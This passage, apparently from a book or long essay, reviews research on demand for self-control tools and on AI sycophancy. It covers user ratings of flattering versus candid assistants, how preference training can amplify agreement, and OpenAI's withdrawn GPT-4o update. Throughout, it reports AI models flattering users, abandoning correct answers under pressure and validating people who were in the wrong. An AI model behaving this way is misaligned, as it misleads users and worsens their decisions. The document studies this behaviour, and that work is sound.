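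Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the most informative test of demand for self-control, an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who finished the study. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded screen time. It also let a randomly chosen 60% set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app blocked further use. Some users could not request more time. Most could, but many of them had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes to get it.

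Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limits. Of those who received the tool, 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks, after the surveys had ended. Participants with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day, or 16% less time, on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than the control group. The effect faded only slightly over 12 weeks, so novelty is unlikely to explain it.

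The researchers asked people who had used the tool for three weeks to choose between keeping it for another three and giving it up for various sums. On average, people would forgo $4.20 to keep it, which is roughly $6 a month, or a little over 50 cents for each hour of phone use avoided. About 58% would forgo at least some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10. A company can't charge each person the most they would pay. At $10 for three weeks, it would have sold the tool to about a fifth of these people and taken in about $2 per person in the whole group.

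The bid may overstate what people would pay. Participants were turning down money from researchers, which may be easier than spending their own. The researchers also carried out the choices of only about 0.2% of participants, though the instructions just said that a computer had selected "some". On the other hand, the study excluded people who already used another app to limit their phone use, about 5% of the initial sample, and they may have been the most eager customers.

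As that 5% shows, few people in this sample had looked for a tool themselves, although the products existed and many were free. When researchers gave them one and helped them set it to match their own ideal, nearly everyone used it. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. A naive user who keeps meaning to set up a restraint tomorrow would behave this way, but so would someone who only mildly wants one and doesn't mind being helped.

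Allcott and colleagues give reasons to doubt that their participants were confused or eager to please, as some of the gym members were. Their participants kept the limits week after week, whereas the gym members made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. People who used tighter limits also bid more for the tool and reported more signs of addiction, a pattern that was missing at the gym. Another part of the same experiment used the method Carrera's team prefers to measure the wish for change, and suggested that this wish was even stronger. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random and independently of who got the limits, $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, over three weeks. Asked to choose between this bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus because it would make them use their phones less. The reply is persuasive that people wanted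 the limits, but less so about the exact figure of $4.20.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted, and people still used their phones 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks afterwards and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. A period of restraint seems to make later restraint easier. The researchers combined this habit effect with the response to limits in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the participants' use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day.

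Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also puts the cost of these problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to what people bid for the tool, although the estimate rests on simplifying assumptions. That sum is modest, and people can overuse something and still be glad to have it. The participants had chosen to take part, and the experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. With the limits, people reported fewer habits such as losing sleep to their phones, but the gain in overall wellbeing was too small to distinguish from chance.

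### When nobody wants to leave alone

Some people want to use a product less but have nothing they can buy to help them do so. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participating student at their university to switch off at the same time. The students knew that the researchers might act on their answers with real money.

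| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user leaves, and others are asked to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave (users' bids) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave (bids of users and nonusers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

TikTok users' bids show that, on average, they would pay to be rid of the platform if everyone else had to leave too, even though the first row alone suggests that it was worth $55 a month to them. Among people who used a platform they wished did not exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave as their main motive. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap.

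The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Sixty per cent of TikTok users made bids that put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. These answers don't contradict each other, because the bids were about a month without TikTok on one campus, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on what users are asked. The Instagram average of $6 is small, and 54% of Instagram users did not put a negative value on it. Students may also be more exposed to this pressure than older people.

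For assistants, the result applies mainly to uses where a person's position depends on what others choose. A student might prefer that nobody on her course had an assistant that writes essays, but still refuse to be the only one without it. The baker's conversation about the rent, by contrast, is private, and she loses nothing if other people's assistants praise them. If she doesn't buy a candid assistant, peer pressure probably isn't the reason, and she can switch without waiting for anyone else.

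### How an assistant changes the bargain

An assistant can apply a softer restraint within a conversation than a deposit contract's penalty or a phone limit's block. Study modes do this when they have learners try a problem before seeing the answer. The baker might ask the assistant one morning to begin with the numbers whenever she brings up her plan. If she asked for help with the plan's wording that evening, it could remind her of that request and give her the rent figure first, then help with the wording. She would give up much less than someone whose phone has locked, so people who would refuse a hard lock may accept this.

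The assistant could also adapt to her, which would reduce the loss of flexibility that most weakens the case for commitment in Laibson's model. A deadline stays fixed however the day turns out, whereas an assistant could put off the criticism on the evening after the funeral. But only she knows how bad an evening is, and by then she has a reason to exaggerate. Rejecting every excuse would make the assistant as rigid as the deadline, but accepting them all would remove the restraint, and a sycophantic model is likely to accept too many. A fixed allowance of, say, two exceptions a month would avoid arguments over excuses but would still be somewhat rigid.

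The greatest weakness of a candour setting is that the user can switch it off in a second. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes earlier research which found that self-control tools generally reduce screen time more when their limits are stricter or harder to get round, and users believe this too. Apple's own limits are easy to ignore. Even in the phone experiment, where many users had to wait for extra time, the limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if nobody had overridden them. Use actually fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people asked for more time. A candour setting might lose a similar share of its effect, or more, since users can open another assistant without waiting.

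A phone user also knows when she has broken her limit, because she has to press something. Someone who wants praise from an AI can get it by asking what is most promising about the plan, and may not notice that she has got around her own rule. When limits reduced time on the chosen apps, half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. The equivalent for the baker would be getting an honest review of the spreadsheet and flattery about everything else.

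Price, however, favours adoption. A developer can add a candour setting for very little, and Laibson expected that people might well adopt commitments that were free or nearly free. The phone experiment suggests that many more people would use such a setting if the product offered it during set-up and helped them choose its strength. But a free setting earns nothing directly, so a developer that built a good one would have to recover the cost by attracting or keeping subscribers. The roughly $6 a month that people bid for phone limits is only a loose guide to how much that might be worth.

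Buyers may not need to understand their own weakness. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes two ways people can end up with restraint. Some seek it because they foresee their present bias. Others, including people who don't foresee it, choose organisations whose members have done well in the past, and those organisations happen to use restraint. Someone might choose a strict school for its results without thinking about her own willpower. A candid assistant could win customers in the same way if people could see that its users opened sounder businesses or learned more. The baker would need to find enough other bakers who had used it and learn how their shops turned out.

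## How users rate flattering and candid assistants

Phone limits and savings accounts show what people will give up for self-control, but not whether they like talking to a candid assistant. Several research teams have tested this by having people use and rate assistants with different amounts of sycophancy. Their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people preferred the flattering assistant. In another study, they liked a candid assistant less than an ordinary one but did not rate extra flattery any higher. In a third, they liked extra flattery slightly less.

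Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have applied "sycophancy" to agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user too much and withholding corrections. Two studies of sycophancy may therefore have tested different things, so the instructions given to each assistant matter as much as the ratings it received.

### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had decided that the user had. Each participant read one reply, which either defended the behaviour or explained why it was wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people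 discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI model for eight rounds.

Participants scored the flattering replies roughly 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also reported 6 to 9% more trust and a 13% higher likelihood of coming back with similar questions. In the live chats, the flattering replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

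The same replies changed how people judged themselves. After the live chats, users of the flattering model felt 25% more in the right than users of the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because users reward the behaviour that harms them.

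The scope of that conclusion depends on what the flattering model was compared with. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the three experiments and 1,604 people, and reports 9% higher quality ratings for flattery in both. It also gives the instructions for the live chats. The flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, the live-chat experiment compared something close to an ordinary assistant with one instructed to disapprove.

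The critical assistant faulted every user regardless of the story, which a candid assistant would not do. The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants were presumably told they were wrong when they were right, and they would have had good reason to rate that advice poorly. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. The flattering reply's lead was even larger in those disputes, at 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. People seem to give criticism lower ratings even when most outsiders would call it deserved.

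None of the three experiments included a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval, which makes a neutral version hard to build. Without one, there is a wide gap between the two versions they tested.

### The candid assistant against the default

Naveed and Fain tested more of that range by setting up one model, GPT-5.4-mini, in four ways. The candid version, which they call "objective", had the instructions described earlier. A mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. A strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong. The fourth was the default.

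They first ran all four through standard tests, then had people use them.

| Version | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after pressure | User satisfaction, compared with the candid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 20% | 82% | – |
| Default | 50% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.52 |

The framing column shows how often the model took the user's assumptions for granted in questions about personal and social situations. The next column shows how often it ended up with the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. Without such pressure, all four versions scored between 53 and 54% on a general knowledge exam. The instructions therefore had little effect on the model's general knowledge but a very large effect on its accuracy under pressure.

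The last column comes from 200 people who used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the candid version and 4.41 for the default, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. People also found the candid version less respectful than any of the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures. The strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers in the tests, yet its users were about as satisfied as those with the default.

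Participants had no chance to see those failures, because the policy questions have no right answers and the factual tests did not involve them. Naveed and Fain stress that their participants did not knowingly prefer errors. The candid assistant's rating of 3.76 is also above the middle of the scale. Most people found it acceptable but liked the alternatives better.

This candid version agreed with the user's stated opinion 55% of the time, compared with 72% for the default, in a test where 50% would mean no lean towards that opinion. Users still preferred the default even though the candid version was close to neutral on this test, so the harshness of the critical model can't fully explain the result that Cheng's team found.

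The candid version may have received lower ratings because it unsettled people. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default, although the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. The candid version changed no more minds than the others did. Becoming less certain about the four-day week does little if any harm, and it might help someone who wanted to think the question through, but it probably doesn't feel helpful at the time.

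A second study tested for a benefit that a grader could measure. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions and revised their drafts themselves. People with the candid version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. But final quality did not differ significantly when an AI grader scored the emails without being told which version had given the feedback. Every group improved by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale.

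Candour therefore lowered satisfaction in the discussions and produced no detectable gain in the emails. The email result is weak evidence about harder work, because a complaint about headphones rarely rests on a mistaken assumption that needs pointing out. Naveed and Fain report satisfaction only for the discussions, so their results don't show how people feel about candid feedback when they have a draft to improve.

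### More flattery than the default

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied what happens when an assistant becomes more flattering than usual. They asked about 1,500 American adults to each make ten of 30 decisions familiar from economics, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with one of two bots. The ordinary bot had instructions designed to mimic products such as ChatGPT. The other bot had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. That sentence raised the share of the bot's arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62% to 77%.

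Participants rated the more flattering bot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, a difference significant at the 1% level, and 0.03 points less enjoyable, significant at the 5% level. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on this choice for 1% of participants, which gave people a small reason to answer honestly. On average about 65% wanted the same one. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering bot, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level and may well be chance.

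These effects are tiny. Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and people preferred the newer model on all three measures, by about three times as much as they preferred the ordinary bot to the flattering one. For this kind of task, a more capable model did more for a bot's ratings than either level of flattery.

The experiment also shows that a default model can be somewhat sycophantic and still help people. After talking to the ordinary bot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. On questions with a right answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic bot to push people further apart. The ordinary bot flattered its users, but it also mentioned things they had overlooked.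 The more flattering bot hardly moved people away from their first leanings. It made them more certain of their decisions than the ordinary bot did, and apparently reduced their errors by less.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng's team compared flattery with its opposite but had no group that decided without AI. A user who prefers the default assistant to a candid one may therefore be choosing an assistant that helps, but less than the candid one would.

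### Where approval levels off

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparisons are lined up.

| Experiment | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Had to disapprove | Endorsed users about as often as commercial models | The more sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Candid | Default | The default |
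| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to the default | Had to build the user's confidence | The default, by a little |

Users rate an assistant more highly as it moves from criticism towards the flattery of an ordinary commercial model. With more flattery than that, ratings level off or fall slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation people like best.

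They looked for signs of this in the market by sending the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. In their first replies, all 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary bot, and all were less sycophantic than its flattering one. A few of the earliest models were less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, too little to distinguish from chance. Even if that trend continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the flattering bot. If each increase in flattery won more customers, sycophancy would probably have risen faster.

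The evidence is indirect, however. The messages were about economic decisions, so the results could miss whether models have become more likely to take a user's side in a family quarrel. All the models also ran with the same short instructions, whereas companies give their own products longer ones. And the trend could be flat because companies were limiting sycophancy for other reasons, such as fear of bad publicity.

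If the pattern holds, a developer that watches only ratings has little reason to make its assistant more flattering and no reason to make it more candid. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, the move from default to candid lowered satisfaction by about ten times as many points as the extra flattery lowered usefulness in the economic decisions. None of these experiments tested an assistant just slightly more candid than the default, so the effect of a smaller step is unknown. An experiment by Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy may help to fill this gap. It is still under way, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where they work.

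### Taste or failure to notice

Users may rate a flattering answer highly because they like agreement for its own sake, and would go on liking it even after learning that the answer was wrong. Or they may want the truth and mistakenly believe they have heard it. The difference matters commercially because better information would create demand for candid assistants only among the second group.

People who care only about the truth can appear to prefer flattery, because they rate answers by what they believe at the time. Suppose a baker is 80% sure of her rent figure and would give a correct answer 5 stars and a wrong one 1 star, whether or not it agreed with her. If the assistant confirms her figure, she expects the answer to deserve 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 stars. If it gives another figure, she expects at most 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. She therefore rates agreement at least 2.4 stars higher,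 even though she cares only about accuracy. If the landlord's quote later shows that she was wrong, she would give the confirmation 1 star and a correct objection 5.

Now give her a taste for agreement worth t stars. If a is the number of stars that correctness is worth to her (here 4) and p is her confidence in her own answer, then, taking her confidence as fixed:

extra stars for agreement before she knows the truth = a(2p − 1) + t

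extra stars for agreement between two answers she knows are wrong = t

An ordinary rating measures only the first quantity. To measure a user's taste separately, a researcher has to tell her the truth before she rates.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in May in which 800 American adults would answer 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of these, participants would see an AI-generated answer, estimate how likely it was to be correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. Half the participants would learn the right answer before rating and half afterwards. Some would get questions on English and mathematics, while others would get questions about demographic groups in the United States, on which people often hold mistaken beliefs.

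The design controls the content and tone of the AI's answers, which is hard to do in conversation. The AI agrees or disagrees with the participant, and is right or wrong, at random, within limits set by the participant's own answer. Its wording comes from fixed templates, so answers that disagree are no colder than those that agree. Participants have a reason to rate honestly because their ratings help determine what kind of AI answers they could get later. The researchers planned to measure how much people would pay for an AI fitted to those ratings.

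If people who already know the correct answer still give more stars to wrong answers that match their own, they like being agreed with. If only people who rate before learning the correct answer do this, they were failing to notice errors. The registration reports large pilot effects, of at least 0.62 standard deviations, but does not give their direction. Caprini and colleagues planned to finish in May but do not appear to have published any results.

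The other experiments offer clues about both explanations. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model, which suggests that many of them did not recognise the flattery. Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, however, had no right answer, so a failure to notice errors can't easily explain why people still rated the candid version lower.

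People may also fail to notice flattery because they have nothing to compare it with. In the experiments by Cheng's team and by Naveed and Fain, each participant used only one version of the assistant. Someone who has heard only praise for her plan can't tell what concerns a different assistant would have raised. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both bots, for three or four decisions each, and slightly preferred the less flattering one. But in a study of companion chatbots, 54.6% of people offered a choice of three bots picked the sycophantic one. Still, the baker could learn something in five minutes by giving the same plan to two assistants, and a company with a candid product might benefit from encouraging her to do so.

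### Praise and agreement

Naveed and Fain's candid version differed from the default in manner as well as substance. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, get to the point quickly and stop once it had made it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant delivered it.

A rough comparison suggests that manner played some part. The satisfaction penalty in the policy discussions was about 16% of the scale's range. In the live chats about quarrels, the critical model treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, but the quality penalty was only about 8% of the range. People are unlikely to mind disagreement about plastic bags twice as much as condemnation of how they treated a friend. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because satisfaction and quality are different measures and the studies used different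 models.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four bots. Two complimented the user and two kept a neutral tone. Within each pair, one bot shifted its position towards the user's opinion and the other stayed balanced.

Shifting towards the user's view made the bot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it was complimentary, but had the opposite effect when its tone was neutral. This fits what Sun and Wang had suggested before the study, that praise and a convenient change of mind might together look like a tactic, while either alone might seem sincere. The result also implies that users may notice crude flattery but be fooled by a subtler kind, in which an assistant drops its objections without offering praise.

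Among the complimentary bots, the balanced one earned more trust than the one that gave way, so a warm assistant that holds its ground could do better than a warm flatterer. Among the neutral bots, however, the one that gave way earned more trust. Naveed and Fain's candid version was plain in tone and firm in its views, like the less trusted neutral bot, so their result may overstate the disadvantage of candour.

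Cheng's team found less reason to rely on warmth in an experiment that also compared a friendly, informal style with a machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings or on people's wish to return. The friendly style did narrow the flattering reply's lead in moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity, but this result only just reached significance. Friendliness in that experiment meant sounding like a close friend, which is different from giving credit for what someone has done well. The baker might take the rent correction better from an assistant that first told her, truthfully, that her ingredient cost estimates were good, but none of these experiments tested that.

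### Quarrels and practical tasks

Another explanation may be that what people want from an assistant depends on the subject. Someone who has fallen out with her sister may want support, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this when they asked people which tasks they most wanted to discuss with an AI. Participants asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. The researchers accept that flattery may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake. Their 30 tasks included moral choices, and the ordinary bot made people's decisions more similar on those about as much as on other tasks, but a choice such as how to divide $3 with a stranger has little bearing on a person's self-image.

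A small study of moral dilemmas suggests that people don't always prefer a flattering assistant, even on personal subjects. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to discuss three imagined situations with chatbots, such as whether to tell a friend that her fiancé has been unfaithful. One bot praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. Another avoided judgement and said the decision was entirely theirs. A third set out the pros and cons of each option and asked whether the participant had considered both sides. Every participant used all three bots, each for a different dilemma.

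People felt supported by the two sycophantic bots but found those conversations unproductive. The balanced bot made them uncomfortable at first, but they came to see those conversations as more meaningful. Participants changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions, but their confidence in it rose by 9.0 points out of 100 with the sycophantic bot that praised them and 8.4 with the one that stayed non-committal, compared with 4.7 with the balanced bot. A non-committal assistant that tells the baker "only you can decide" may sound respectful while leaving out the rent figure.

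The study had only 31 participants, all fairly experienced AI users, so it is weaker evidence than the larger experiments. The dilemmas were also imaginary, so nobody was criticized for something they had really done. Still, the study suggests that in personal matters too, the appeal of flattery depends on the alternative. Participants preferred a flattering model to one that had to condemn the user, but found flattery much less attractive when the alternative was a model that helped them think.

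A business plan has elements of both kinds of task. The baker can check the rent, but the plan is also her own work and her hope of a different life. Default models give more positive feedback when users express that kind of attachment. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an AI judge compared feedback on the same piece of work with and without a remark from the user. When the two differed, the default model's feedback was more positive with the remark 80% of the time if the user said they had written the work, and 95% of the time if they said they really liked it. The candid version was less affected, at 64% and 65%, but still above the 50% that would mean the remark made no difference.

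### Ratings after one conversation

All these ratings followed short conversations. People exchanged about three or four messages with the assistant in each of Naveed and Fain's discussions, and the average chat in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted three minutes. Cheng's participants said they would probably return, but saying so cost them nothing, unlike the bids that another research project, PRISM-X, asked people to make.

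Nobody had time to act on the advice and see how it turned out. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants spent about an hour on their ten tasks, and the ordinary bot's effect on their decisions showed no trend over that time. There is therefore no sign that people quickly learned to use its advice differently, though an hour is too short to tell whether they would eventually.

The assistant would learn more by asking the baker about its advice again after she had the landlord's quote than by asking for another rating on the same evening. She would then know the actual rent when she rated the advice, much like the participants who see the correct answer first in the trial that Caprini and colleagues designed. This would work for the rent, which she will know within weeks, but less well for a credence good such as advice on whether to open the bakery at all.

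## What users pay for and how their approval trains the next model

Rating an assistant is free, so a five-star rating is weak evidence of what a user would give up to keep it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to bid money for assistants they had just used. The participants were 530 people in 52 countries who had taken part in the original PRISM survey about two years earlier.

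### Bids for four assistants

Each participant talked to four AI models side by side without knowing which was which. All four came from Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes for anyone to use. The generic model was a small Llama as Meta released it. The pooled model had extra training on the ratings that PRISM participants gave in 2023. The personal model had the same extra training, plus a separate adjustment for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions included a description of the user.

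Participants held four conversations: one on any subject, one on something important to them, one on a controversy and one on their emotional wellbeing. After at least two minutes on each, they ranked and rated the models and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

The bidding followed a rule devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The seller has a price that the bidder doesn't know. If her bid is at least that high, she buys at the seller's price rather than her bid, and if it is lower, she gets nothing. Suppose a subscription is worth $3 a week to the baker. If she bids $5 and the price is $4, she pays $4 for something worth $3. If she bids $2 and the price is $2.50, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her. A bid of exactly $3 avoids both mistakes whatever the price, so she has no reason to exaggerate or haggle.

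Nobody paid for or received a subscription, but the instructions described a real sale, and participants learned only at the end that the researchers could not provide subscriptions. They may therefore have bid more carefully than people who know a question is hypothetical. Kirk and colleagues still recommend that future studies use real stakes.

| Model | Weekly bid, compared with the generic model | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
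|---|---|---|
| Personal | +$0.43 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | +$0.33 | +4.3 |
| Prompted | −$0.22 | −3.6 |

The average bid was $2.96, and 18% of bids were zero. People bid 43 cents a week more for the personal model than for the generic one, a premium of 15%, or about $1.86 a month. Most of that premium came from training on what people in general had liked. Tailoring the model to the individual added only 10 cents, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

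The premiums are more reliable than the average bid. Bids were noticeably lower among participants who better understood what a winning bidder pays, which suggests that confusion inflated the average. Adjusting for participants' understanding did not change the premiums.

### What the premium was for

An AI grader scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on sycophancy, specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) and opinionatedness. The researchers then estimated how each trait related to users' ratings, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

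| Trait | Change after training on ratings | Rating points associated with one more point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Multiplying the two columns roughly estimates how much each trait contributed to the trained models' higher ratings. The two trained models scored about 7 rating points higher than the other two on average. Extra sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 of those points and extra specificity for about 2.2. If bids rose in proportion to ratings, the added sycophancy was worth about 8 cents a week. These are correlations, and users may also influence the models' sycophancy, since a model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when users became more flattering towards it.

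Participants also tended to choose longer replies, with each additional 100 characters in a first reply associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The trained models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the personal model kept a significant lead.

The bids don't show how much people would pay for candour, because none of the four models was instructed or trained to be candid. The trained models' replies were only half a point more sycophantic than the others', and they were also longer, friendlier and more specific, so the bids reflect all of these traits together. The researchers did not check whether the replies were accurate, and participants had no time to act on them. Small models like these are also far weaker than the commercial assistants people pay for.

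The estimates do suggest that a candid assistant might compete by being more specific. An assistant that told the baker the actual rents on her street would probably score high for specificity and low for sycophancy. If the relationships in the table held for such a product, a one-point gain in specificity would slightly more than offset a two-point drop in sycophancy. This extrapolates well beyond the small differences in the experiment, but a developer could easily test it.

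When shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that these still reflected their preferences. People can want truthfulness, the most common wish in the PRISM survey, for years and still give slightly higher ratings to flattery.

### How ratings shape the next model

Preference training adjusts a model to produce more of the responses people rated or chose as better. A developer collects ratings, trains on them, releases the new model and collects ratings again. PRISM-X followed one round of this process. People rated answers in 2023, the researchers trained models on those ratings, and in 2025 people preferred the trained models, which were more sycophantic. The researchers did not train another model on the 2025 ratings, so the study doesn't show what further rounds would do.

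In principle, training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Kirk and colleagues used versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting, here called k, keeps the model close to its starting point, and a smaller k lets it move further. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one agreeable and one candid, and raters choose the agreeable one with probability p. If training runs to completion, the mathematics of the method gives:

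odds of the agreeable answer after training = odds before × (p/(1 − p))^(1/k)

If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, p is 0.55 and k is 0.1, the odds of it agreeing become (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1. After training, the model agrees 88% of the time, even though raters chose the candid answer in 45% of comparisons. The effect is weaker in practice because real answers differ in many other ways and developers usually stop training earlier.

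*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that raters favour sycophantic responses. The researchers found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the preference models that stand in for them during training sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one.

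More recent work suggests that raters are less to blame. Because agreement is often the right response, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separates agreement with sound claims from agreement with bad ones. It uses an AI grader to examine three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains choices by crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena records votes by visitors to a public website. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values and draws on annotators in five countries.

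The gaps below show how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | User is right about a fact | User is wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was modest and often concentrated where agreement was appropriate. The exception most relevant to the baker is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favoured validation when the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter. This resembles what Cheng's team found with quarrels. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. What a developer learns about flattery can therefore depend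 on whom it asks and how.

Ratings can teach sycophancy even when every rater is fair. If users are right most of the time, the better answer usually agrees with them, so a model may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains and rebalancing it before training.

The researchers also found sources of sycophancy other than human raters. Developers often use AI judges to grade a model's answers, and a judge told to value supportiveness or social harmony may reward agreement. In a test on one small model, grading rules that emphasised such values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than rules that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and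 sometimes lowered it. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

The research comes from Meta, which builds AI models and has an interest in what gets blamed for sycophancy. If the finding holds, a developer could remove the sycophancy that comes from grading rules and user profiles without necessarily losing much approval, because users' choices did not cause it.

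### The update OpenAI withdrew

The clearest commercial example of the feedback loop going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

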